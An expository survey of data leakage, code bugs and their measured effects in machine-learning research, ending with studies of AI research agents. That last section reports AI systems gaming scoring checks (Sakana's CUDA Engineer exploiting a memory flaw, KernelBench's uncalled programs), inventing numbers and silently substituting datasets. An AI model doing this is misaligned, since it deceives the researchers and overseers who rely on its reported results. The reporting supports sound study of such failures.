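Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews in which specialists had reported errors in their own field's use of machine learning, and added up the affected papers. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted 329 papers in 17 fields, from 20 reviews. The journal version a year later had 22 reviews but only 294 papers. The total probably fell because the preprint had counted every paper examined in two of the reviews, 62 in radiology and 30 in computer security, rather than only the affected ones. Later figures for those reviews are 16 and 22.

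The later figures come from a running list on the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. In May 2024 it contained 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. Twenty of the reviews have figures for both the papers examined and the papers affected, which makes it possible to calculate a share. These are some of them:

| Field | Papers examined | Papers affected | Share |
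|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Radiology (2022 review) | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Computer security | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 | 68% |
| Genomics | 41 | 23 | 56% |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology (2021 review) | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 | 19% |
| Neuroimaging | 122 | 18 | 15% |

Across all 20 reviews, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) were affected. Without the law review, the share is 48%. The shares in the two radiology reviews differ by a factor of three, so a field's share evidently depends a good deal on which papers the reviewers picked and which faults they looked for.

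### Counts from 2025 and 2026

In *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis that Narayanan advised, Jerdee (2025) used language models to search for more cases. The search narrowed 5 million papers to 1,000 and doubled the number of known affected papers, which would bring the total to roughly 1,300. Jerdee also found signs of thousands more. But a search designed to find affected papers can only raise the count, and gives little evidence of how common they are.

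Recent reviews of single topics are more useful for that, but their findings differ. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reports that 25 of 40 studies (62.5%) had selected features or filled in missing values before splitting the data. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rates 85 of 91 studies (93%) as having a low risk of leakage. Neuroimaging researchers may have become more careful, but the reviewers relied on the papers' descriptions of data handling, and a paper can describe a clean split that the code did not carry out.

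### Civil war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of political science shows how much reviewers can miss by reading only the papers. Political scientists have long predicted civil wars with logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of factors such as income and population. Several papers had claimed that more complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, did much better.

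Kapoor and Narayanan searched the literature from 2016 to 2021 and found 15 papers that tested predictions of civil war on separate data. They examined the code of the 12 papers that had shared their complete code and data, and found leakage in four. Those four were the only ones of the 12 that claimed an advantage for complex models over logistic regression.

The earliest of the four was by David Muchlinski and colleagues (2016). More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. They filled the gaps with a program that processed the training and test cases together, including the labels that marked each test case as war or peace. The program therefore used the answers to guess the missing values, and the prediction model could then infer the answers from those values. This helped random forests most, because the guessed values clustered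 in narrow ranges that a random forest can pick out and logistic regression cannot.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Yu Wang (2019) reused the filled-in training data from that paper. Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake. Their features included other databases' counts of civil wars in progress, which nearly reveal the answer.

Kapoor and Narayanan corrected each error and otherwise changed as little as possible. The first three rows below show AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last row shows accuracy.

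| Study | Complex model, reported | Best logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Yu Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

The advantage disappears or shrinks to almost nothing in every case. In the last study, predicting that each country would do the same as the year before was 97.5% accurate, slightly better than either model.

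These corrections don't show that logistic regression is the better method. The test set in the first study contained only 19 outbreaks of war, which is probably too few to distinguish 0.64 from 0.68. Kapoor and Narayanan also do not endorse testing on data that is 95% missing. The four failures come from two mistakes, since three of the papers rely on the same filled-in data or the same method of filling it in. The mistake in those three is arguably a bug, because the authors presented their scores as performance on unseen cases, but the code had used the answers to those cases. The second mistake, the choice of features in the fourth paper, looks more like a design error.

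Yu Wang and another team each published a critique of the Muchlinski paper, but neither noticed the leakage involving the missing values. It was still in the revised code that Muchlinski's team released in response. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found any of the errors by reading the papers.

### How much leakage changes a score

The civil war study is unusual because Kapoor and Narayanan recalculated the results. Most of the reviews on their list establish that a paper has leakage without measuring how the leakage affected its results.

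In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) examined 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and found leakage in about 65%. A common fault was to cut each person's recording into segments a few seconds long and then split the segments at random between training and test data. The same people then appear in both sets, so the model can score well by recognising individuals instead of the illness.

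The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without. Those figures come from different experiments, which might differ in other ways. But six papers tried both kinds of split on the same data, and their average accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 99% with leakage to 88% without.

Racz and Csukly also ran their own tests on three public datasets. With a model based on decision trees, splitting the data by person instead of by segment lowered accuracy from 95% to 82% on one dataset and from 97% to 65% on another. Guessing would score about 50%. The 82% result still supports the claim that EEG contains signs of schizophrenia, though not the claim of 95% accuracy. The 65% result comes from only 28 people and leaves it doubtful whether EEG contains such signs at all. Leaky feature selection had a negligible effect when they kept half of about 400 features, but it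 added 7 to 10 percentage points in a different set-up that kept only ten.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effects of leakage much more widely by running leaky and clean versions of the same experiment on up to 2,047 datasets.

| Leakage | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling features using all the data | 0.000 |
| Deciding when to stop training by the test score | +0.008 |
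| Selecting features on all the data, with more than one feature per ten cases | +0.018 |
| Choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |

Rescaling, which textbooks often use to illustrate leakage, made no measurable difference. The two largest effects in the table both come from selecting the best-scoring option on the test data. But Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random, so part of the 0.040 reflects a configuration that really was better. The gain from choosing the best-scoring seed also fell below 0.01 on datasets with at least 5,000 cases.

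Roth's main datasets were tables in which each row is a separate case, so the small effects may not hold for EEG segments or repeated images of one patient. Roth's results do show that two papers on the same list of leakage cases could have very different problems. Roth nevertheless describes the 294 papers in the 2023 survey as having invalidated results, while Kapoor and Narayanan call them only "affected". They state on their website that a reproducibility failure means that the evidence for a claim falls short or that the claim holds in fewer circumstances, not that the claim is wrong.

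### Why the surveys don't give a rate

Kapoor and Narayanan collected only reviews that had found errors, and specialists are more likely to review a topic when they already suspect a problem. The 55% share is therefore probably higher than the share among all scientific papers that use machine learning.

The total of 648, however, is certainly too low. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call it "a vast underestimate". They suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers put more effort into checking earlier work. Most of the reviewers also read only the papers and not the code, which would have missed all four of the civil war errors.

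Nearly all of these papers apply machine learning to another science. Researchers in those fields can usually see the whole dataset while they build a model, whereas people who develop machine learning methods often use a standard test set that someone else set aside. A fixed test set prevents some kinds of leakage, but researchers can still use test scores to make choices during training, as some of the recommender-system researchers did.

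Language models are another source of leakage, because companies train them on huge amounts of internet text that may include the test questions. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research that uses language models, found leakage in 57% of papers. In a controlled experiment, adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.08 to 0.11. Leakage is much harder to establish with commercial models, since outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

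None of these surveys records whether the authors intended what their code did, so they can't be used to estimate the share of papers with a bug. They are better evidence for the last step of the calculation, which is how often a changed score overturns a paper's conclusion. In the civil war study this happened in all four papers, but their conclusions depended on one model beating another, and Kapoor and Narayanan were looking at severe leakage.

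### Checklists for authors

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, such as how they handled duplicates and why each feature would be available at prediction time. They later helped write *REFORMS* (2023), a broader checklist with 32 items in eight modules that covers the reporting of a study from its design to its evaluation. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes the checklist as the consensus of 19 researchers from several disciplines. *Science Advances* published the checklist in 2024.

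Advocates of checklists argue that researchers can easily avoid most leakage once they know what to look for, and that ordinary peer review often misses it. A study that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy had leakage, as did a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found the error.

A checklist depends on the authors' answers, which a reviewer can't verify without the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan tried the info sheet on the four civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every error, but they already knew what the errors were. Muchlinski's team had revised their code after two published critiques without noticing the leak, so they could have filled in the sheet wrongly without realizing it.

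## Inspecting research code and measuring what its bugs change

Anyone who has a study's code can look for bugs directly instead of inferring them from a failed rerun or an impossible score. They can also repair a bug, or add one on purpose, and see how the results change. Inspections have found faults in most of the research code and shared libraries they covered, but experiments suggest that most individual bugs leave a given result unchanged.

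### How many bugs to expect

Soergel's estimate multiplies five guesses for each of two imaginary programs:

| Quantity | Medium-sized biology analysis | Short, carefully tested program |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of lines that run | 20% | 100% |
| Errors per 1,000 lines | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that an error meaningfully changes the result | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the wrong result looks plausible | 10% | 50% |
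| Harmful errors per run (the product) | 2 | 0.05 |

The short program has a higher plausibility figure because testing has already removed the bugs that produce absurd output. If bugs occur independently and a run has an average of m harmful ones, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), which is 86% for the first program and 5% for the second.

The assumed error rates are not extreme. Soergel cites an estimate that commercial software ships with 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, and judges that even the most careful companies rarely get below 1. Graduate students write most scientific analysis code, usually without training in software engineering, so a rate of 10 errors per 1,000 lines could well be too low.

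The figure of 100,000 lines looks too high. Soergel's own list of typical program sizes gives 1,000 to 10,000 lines for the code behind a bioinformatics study, so most of the 100,000 would have to be in libraries. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* examined 48 bioinformatics projects that averaged 19,134 lines each. They were well-known tools with an average of 603 citations, so the code for an ordinary study is probably shorter. With 19,134 lines and Soergel's other assumptions for the biology analysis, a run would have 0.38 harmful errors on average and a 32% chance of at least one.

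Measuring the number of bugs per line would require finding every bug in a sample of research programs. In each of their inspections, researchers have looked only for particular kinds of bug.

### One calculation in ten libraries

Lalakiya (2026), in *A level is not a rank*, examined how ten software libraries perform a single step of conformal prediction. This method puts a range around a model's prediction so that the true value falls inside it a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The program sets aside n labelled cases, measures how far the model missed on each one, and sorts the misses by size. A new miss is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 gaps that the sorted misses create, so

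chance that a new miss is no larger than the r-th smallest = r / (n + 1)

With 20 cases, the 18th smallest miss gives a range that covers 18/21, or 86%, of new cases. The 19th gives 90.5%, so a program must use the 19th to guarantee at least 90%.

Programmers usually get this number from a standard function that takes a percentage instead of a position in the list, and the conversion can go wrong. In the forecasting library statsforecast, the conversion gives position 18.05. Lalakiya ran the library on 250 real monthly series, and its ranges contained the true value 86.4% of the time. Using the 19th miss instead raised this to 90.4% on the same data.

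In another forecasting library, darts, the effect depends on how many cases the user sets aside. With 10, 30 or 50 cases, the conversion happens to give the right position, so coverage is unaffected. With 15, 35 or 55, the position is one too low, and coverage fell by 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points. A researcher who tested darts with only the first set of sizes would conclude that the code was correct.

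By default, statsforecast sets aside only two cases for measuring forecast errors, and this setting produced the worst result. A 90% range requires the third smallest error, which doesn't exist with two cases, but the library returns a range anyway. That range covered 58.4% of the test values.

All seven audited implementations for ordinary tables of data, as opposed to forecasts, used a high enough position in every test. Some of the forecasting faults may not strictly be bugs, because the libraries' documentation describes a simple percentile of past errors without specifying the position that the theory requires. Lalakiya reported the defects to the developers, who had merged six of the fixes by mid-November 2026.

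Reading the code was not enough for Lalakiya to classify four of the 39 places where the libraries do this conversion, and three of those four behaved differently from what the code suggested. One bug can also hide another. A function in the library sktime sets the width of its one-step forecast ranges from two-step errors, which are usually larger, so the ranges are too wide. In a simulation, they covered 96.7% of values, but coverage fell to 88.7% when Lalakiya fixed only that bug, because a position error like the one in statsforecast was also making the ranges too narrow.

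Lalakiya chose specific libraries instead of sampling them, and did not look for papers that used them. The audit therefore shows how a fault in a popular library can make a stated confidence level wrong, but not how many published confidence levels are wrong.

### Scans of published research code

*scicode-lint* covers many more kinds of fault. Its software uses a small language model to answer 66 questions about each program, such as whether it calculates averages over the data before splitting off the test set. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checks each fault that the small model reports. Among 32 papers that apply machine learning to other sciences, the larger model confirmed at least one reported fault in the code of 24 (75%). The developer drew a second sample after the final changes to the questions, and there the larger model confirmed at least one in 12 of 17 papers (71%).

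Most of the confirmed flags mark bugs that are unlikely to have made a published number wrong. One program would fail to load a saved model on a computer without a graphics processor. Another used more and more memory as it ran, and a third ignored the random seed the user gave it. In the first sample, the scanner gave 21 flags its highest severity rating, which covers faults such as data leakage, and the judge confirmed five of them. If only the most severe faults can change a result, those five changed the results of at most five of the 32 papers, or 16%.

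The true share could still be higher than 16%. The scanner read only 13% of the eligible files in the first sample, and it read them one at a time, so it would miss a fault that spans two files. On a separate set of hand-labelled notebooks, it found every case of leakage through preprocessing, but only 18% of the cases where programmers had reused the test data and none where the training and test data overlapped. Some of the five may also be false alarms, since no person checked the judge's verdicts on the papers.

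The bioinformatics study compared code with text rather than looking for faults. For each sentence about methods, a trained model searched the project's code for a matching function. If none of the ten most similar functions scored at least 0.5, the sentence counted as inconsistent. The 22.4% ratio is the average share of inconsistent sentences per project. People checked the model's classifications in ten of the 44 projects and found about 79% of them correct.

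Most of the confirmed mismatches involved missing code. The researchers attributed 55% of the mismatches to authors leaving out parts they considered inessential, such as data preparation scripts. Another 18% involved code that the authors could not easily share, such as code that ran on a private server. The remaining 27% came from mistakes in development or release. In one project, the authors confirmed that they had uploaded an old version that lacked part of the training loss.

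Only one of the nine examples the study prints has code that clearly does something different from the text. In that example, the paper describes cutting images into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, but the code uses 112 by 112. Missing code can't produce a wrong number, though it can prevent outsiders from checking whether a number is wrong. The conflicting settings that Wang and colleagues' agents found in most of their 36 machine learning papers are more direct evidence of a possible fault.

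### Silent bugs in shared software

Several teams have collected silent bugs from the public lists where users report problems with machine learning software. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) examined 1,168 resolved reports about Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs that affected users' programs, about 7% of the reports. Silent bugs are underrepresented in such lists, because a user who gets a plausible answer has no reason to report anything.

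Software for very large models also has silent bugs. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 known ones in two NVIDIA packages that train a model on many processors at once, and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. Some of the bugs made a processor use outdated or wrongly scaled numbers, and others made processors exchange results in the wrong order. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running trained language models. A researcher who tests a model through one of these programs could record a low score caused by a bug in the program.

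Popularity does little to protect a program from bugs, because most users never read its code. Soergel gives the example of BLOSUM62, a table of numbers that biologists use to compare proteins. It contained errors that nobody noticed for 15 years. "BLOSUM62 miscalculations improve search performance" reported that the errors made searches work better, which may help explain why they lasted so long.

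Tests of the model itself would miss most silent bugs. *torchtest2* (2026) presents software that checks a PyTorch model before training begins, and its developers compared it with two collections of real bugs. It could not detect 21 of 27 silent bugs because they were in the code surrounding the model. One program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately, so each photograph got some other photograph's label. Another calculated accuracy by comparing two lists of numbers with different shapes.

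Counts like these show where silent bugs occur, but not how the bugs affect a research finding. Measuring that effect requires running the same experiment with and without the bug.

### Padding bugs in speech recognition

Papi and colleagues inspected six widely used implementations of the Conformer for bugs and measured what those bugs changed. The Conformer, a design for speech-processing models, had more than 2,000 citations by late 2023.

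A computer processes audio clips faster in batches, but all the clips in a batch must have the same length, so the program adds filler, called padding, to the end of the shorter ones. Correct code ignores the padding, so a clip should get the same transcript whether the program processes it alone or with 99 others. A simple test, which doesn't require knowing the correct transcript, is to run a finished model with different batch sizes and see whether the output changes. All six programs failed this test because their output changed with the batch size.

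The team traced the failures to three bugs:

1. Some steps in the model combine each moment of audio with its neighbours. The code let the padding beside the end of a clip take on non-zero values, which later steps mixed into the real audio.
2. An early step that shortens the audio to a quarter of its length had the same problem, which corrupted the last moments of each clip.
3. The model uses a table of numbers to keep track of how far apart two moments are. The code shifts the rows of this table, and the shift moved values from the padding into the part that describes real audio.

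Four programs had all three bugs, and a fifth had the second and third. The sixth had only the first, but it doesn't include the steps where the other two occur.

The team then wrote a correct version, put the bugs back, and trained models to transcribe English speech. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Code | 1 clip per batch | 10 clips | 100 clips |
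|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10.52 | 10.52 | 10.52 |
| First bug only | 10.72 | 11.25 | 19.50 |
| Second bug only | 10.73 | 10.74 | 10.74 |
| Third bug only | 10.46 | 10.62 | 10.73 |
| All three bugs | 11.32 | 14.25 | 54.56 |

The versions with bugs also used faster, less precise arithmetic, which by itself raised the error rate from 10.52 to 10.73. The second and third bugs therefore had no measurable effect on their own. Combined with the first bug, though, they raised the error rate far more than the first bug did alone. The three bugs together raised it significantly even when the test used one clip per batch, and so no padding, presumably because they had already affected training.

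An error rate of 11.32 or even 14.25 would not alarm a researcher the way 54.56 would. Earlier models of another type had error rates of 15.6 and 26.61 on the same recordings, so a model whose code had all three bugs would still have seemed well ahead. Rerunning the code with the same batch size would have given the same score every time.

The damage also varied between tasks. The team trained models to translate English speech into German and Spanish. The three bugs did not change the German score with one clip per batch, but they lowered the Spanish score from 30.34 to 28.57 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

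### How the bugs created a false improvement

Papi and colleagues next tested a technique called CTC compression, which shortens the sequences inside the model. The table gives word error rates again.

| Code | Clips per batch | Without compression | With compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 10 or 100 | 10.52 | 10.64 |
| All three bugs | 1 | 11.32 | 10.39 |
| All three bugs | 10 | 14.25 | 10.34 |
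| All three bugs | 100 | 54.56 | 10.81 |

With correct code, compression made the results very slightly worse, by an amount that could easily be chance. With the bugs, it improved them by a statistically significant amount at every batch size, because shorter sequences need less padding and compression therefore reduced the bugs' effect. A researcher using the faulty code would have reported that compression makes speech recognition more accurate. The faulty code also produced the lowest error rate in the table, 10.34.

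The translation results were less clear-cut. With correct code, compression significantly improved translation for two of the eight languages and made it worse for one. With the bugs, it significantly improved translation for four, five or all eight, depending on the batch size. The average gain was 0.29 BLEU points with correct code and between 0.5 and 4.1 with the bugs.

These experiments show that bugs in shared code can reverse a conclusion, but not that they usually do. The team chose compression because they expected it to limit the damage from padding. They did not recheck any published papers, so it isn't known whether these bugs have led to a false published finding.

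Reviewers probably would not have asked about such bugs. The team looked at the review forms of eight leading conferences, journals and reviewing systems. Five forms included a score for reproducibility and three mentioned correctness, but none had a question about whether the code was correct. The team proposed a checklist with questions about testing and code review, and released software that checks whether padding changes a model's output.

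### Bug fixes in PyTorch

Rivera-Landos and colleagues ran a similar comparison on PyTorch itself and got the opposite result. They collected 737 bugs from the release notes of versions 1.1.0 to 1.6.0, then narrowed the list to 115 silent bugs that seemed likely to affect training. They tried to build PyTorch as it was just before and just after each fix, and succeeded for 49 bugs.

The paper says that the researchers excluded 39 of those 49, which would leave ten, but it gives results for 18 and repeats that number in the conclusion. The correct number of exclusions is probably 31, and the error doesn't affect the results.

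For each of the 18 bugs, the researchers trained a model to sort small photographs into ten categories, aiming for 50 runs with the bug and 50 without. Accuracy differed significantly for only one bug. That bug concerned a type of network that the photograph model doesn't contain, so the difference was probably due to chance. Eighteen tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 60% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if no bug has an effect.

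The experiment was sensitive enough to detect small effects. The scores typically varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. With 50 runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is

0.3 × √(2/50) = 0.06 points

A test like this has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference 2.8 times as large as its standard error, which here is 0.17 points. None of the relevant bug fixes produced a significant difference, but changing the random seed did in all three comparisons where the two sides had accidentally used different seeds. The researchers discarded those three comparisons.

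A more serious problem is that the researchers did not check whether the faulty code ever ran, which they call "a huge limitation". PyTorch is a large library, and a model that sorts photographs uses only a small part of it. If none of the 18 bugs was in that part, the experiment compared two effectively identical programs.

A bug in code that never runs can't harm an experiment, so it counts as having no effect when estimating the chance that a random PyTorch bug affects a random study. But it provides no evidence about studies that use the faulty code. Even for the overall estimate, 18 bugs are too few to be precise. If 15% of such bugs affected this model, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 18 did.

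### Programs with bugs added on purpose

*How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?* (Leotta, Olianas and colleagues, 2019) avoided this uncertainty by recording whether each faulty line ran. The team took a small neural network program and a logistic regression program from scikit-learn, a standard library. Software then made 1,308 copies, each with one small change that a programmer might make by accident, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The team ran every copy on nine datasets, six of them artificial.

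| What happened | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The altered line never ran | 39% | 51% |
| It ran, and accuracy stayed the same | 25% | 25% |
| The program crashed or never finished | 27% | 18% |
| Accuracy changed | 9% | 5% |

A researcher would notice a crash and fix it, so it is more useful to exclude the runs that crashed. Accuracy changed in 12% of the remaining neural network runs and 6% of the remaining logistic regression runs. These shares could be a little too low, because two versions of a program can have the same accuracy while making mistakes on different cases.

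Many of the changed scores would not have looked suspicious. Of the 799 runs whose accuracy changed, 14% scored higher and another 44% lost less than a third of their original accuracy. A researcher could easily accept such scores on a dataset where nobody knows what accuracy to expect.

The team also looked for bugs that would pass most tests and then cause a large error. They counted a bug as dangerous if it lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on one dataset and by no more than 5 on the other eight. Thirteen of the 1,308 copies (1%) qualified. In one, a reversed condition barely changed the results on eight datasets but lowered accuracy by 38 points on the ninth, where the task is to sort people into eight classes by height and weight. The library's own tests caught 11 of the 13.

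Random edits only roughly imitate real bugs. Each edit changes a single line, while a real mistake may involve a misunderstanding that affects the whole program. The team had also removed the parts of both programs that classification doesn't use, so the edited lines were more likely to run than lines in a complete library.

### From bugs to papers

The experiments disagree mainly because the researchers chose their bugs differently. Papi and colleagues used a test that detects only bugs that change the output, so every bug they found was bound to matter under some conditions. Rivera-Landos and colleagues chose theirs from a list of repairs to a large library, without knowing whether their model used the repaired parts. Leotta and colleagues spread theirs evenly over code, most of which their experiments used. Their figures of 6% and 12% are the best available estimates of the chance that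 a bug that doesn't crash a program changes its score, but they come from two small programs.

Even when each bug is unlikely to change a paper's results, at least one of them can still be likely to. If a project contains ten bugs and each independently has a 10% chance of changing a reported number, the chance that at least one does so is 65%.

The experiment by Leotta and colleagues also offers a check on Soergel's last two guesses, the chance that an error changes the result and the chance that the wrong result looks plausible. Their product is 1% for the biology analysis and 5% for the short program. Of the experiment's runs that executed the altered line, 7.3% gave an accuracy that was either higher than the original or lower by less than a third. That is somewhat higher than both of Soergel's products, but it includes changes too small for Soergel to have counted as meaningful.

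With this figure and 19,134 lines of code, of which 20% run, Soergel's formula gives a chance of at least one wrong but plausible number of about 24% if there is one error per 1,000 lines, and about 94% if there are ten. None of these studies measured how many errors research code contains, so better values for the other quantities have not made the estimate much more precise.

Whether a wrong number overturns a conclusion depends partly on what the paper claims. A comparison between methods can still hold when a bug affects all of them, as it did on the robot task with the mahjong tile. But when a paper claims 90% coverage for its forecasts, the claim is about the number itself. If the paper used the two-case default in statsforecast, that claim could be badly wrong even if every comparison in the paper was right.

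## Errors in research carried out by AI agents

People planned and ran most of the experiments in the audits described so far. AI research agents, which plan, code, run and write up experiments with little human help, are taking over part of that work. Studies of the agents' errors are small, and most cover poor experimental design or misleading reports rather than bugs, but they give some idea of whether human researchers' error rates apply to agents.

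### From an idea to a paper

An agent combines a language model with a scaffold that lets the model run programs, read files and search the web. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes four stages in The AI Scientist, an agent that the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024:

1. The model reads a description of the problem and some starting code, then proposes ideas.
2. It writes and runs programs to test an idea, usually against a baseline, and revises them after seeing the results.
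3. It analyses the results and makes tables and figures.
4. It writes the paper.

Ordinary bugs can enter at the second and third stages, as they do in human research. The agent also has to choose which of its attempts to pursue. A later version, The AI Scientist v2, runs many experiments as branches of a tree and uses a language model to pick the most promising one at each step. A bad selection rule can therefore distort a paper's results even if all the code works.

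### How much research agents do

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models lead. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous.

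For the estimate, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories. Claude then investigated how much of each kind of task AI does, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so the figure depends on Claude's judgement of its own role.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Both companies were describing internal work, so their reports do not show how many published papers come from agents or how often the agents' results are wrong.

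### Two early cases at Sakana AI

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested the first version of The AI Scientist on ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems. Five of the agent's 12 proposed experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors. Those that ran often gave flawed or misleading results. One experiment meant to save energy reported better accuracy but used more computing resources. Several finished manuscripts contained invented numbers, and the agent sometimes left in placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here".

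The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, so the 42% is only of historical interest. The invented numbers matter more for later systems, because a model can write a figure that no program calculated even when the experiment has no bugs.

Sakana's other case began with a fault in scoring code. Its AI CUDA Engineer rewrote common machine learning operations as faster programs for graphics processors. Sakana AI reported that the system had optimised 186 of 250 operations, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and speed-ups of 50 times or more for some. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user then examined some of the programs and found that the evaluation had not properly checked them. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company acknowledged that its software had taken advantage of a memory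 flaw in the scoring program and so sometimes escaped the check for correct answers.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to a benchmark for this kind of program, explains how such a trick can work. The scoring software runs a correct reference program and the new one, then compares their answers. If the new program does nothing, it finishes almost instantly. The software may then read the reference program's leftover answer from memory, treat it as the new program's, and record a very large speed-up. The lab also saw models write a new program that their code never called, while a simpler one did the work.

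The underlying fault is an ordinary silent bug in human-written software. A human programmer is unlikely to submit an empty program by accident, but a system that generates many programs and keeps the fastest ones will favour any that slip past the check. One way to detect this, used in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, is to hide some tests from the agent and see whether its gains carry over to them.

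### Controlled tests of four flaws

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for flaws in how they chose datasets, handled test data, chose metrics and selected results. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, that neither agent's model could have seen in its training data.

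In the first test, the agents had to choose four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 chose easier datasets more often when it could see the best previous scores, which were higher on those datasets. With the scores visible, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% without them. A high previous score is also harder to beat, so this preference did not necessarily make its own results look better.

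In the second test, the team secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that the agent had used the test answers. Neither agent did this in any of its 20 runs. In seven of the 40 runs, the agent used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset. The papers often did not disclose this. The reason recorded in the logs from one run was faster training or prototyping.

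Three of those seven runs had a test accuracy of 100%. The agent had almost certainly tested its method on new data with clean labels. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, the chance that 50 randomly chosen cases all have the right label is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. A reader of the paper could mistake the result for a perfect score on the original task.

The third test offered two equally valid metrics and was set up so that results looked worse on one of them. Both agents chose what to report arbitrarily, but not to make their results look better. When the metrics were listed in one order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs. When the order was reversed, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and used substitutes such as the F1 score or the training loss.

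The clearest problem appeared in the fourth test. Both agents use a language model to choose which of several attempts to build on or report, and that model has access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues ranked the five attempts in each set by their scores on the training and validation data. The test scores originally followed the same order. The team then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and repeated the selection. The table shows how often each attempt was selected.

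| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

In an experiment that reversed the scores so that the attempt with the best test score had the worst other scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose that attempt about half the time. Selecting attempts by test score is data leakage, even if the code for each experiment is correct. The experiment does not show how much this practice inflates an ordinary result, because test and validation scores rarely conflict so sharply.

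### Finding the flaws from the paper or from the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could find these flaws. For each flaw, they collected 200 projects, half of them with the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of every step.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
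|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than guessing when it had only the paper. When it also had the logs and code, its recall rose from 47% to 78%, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

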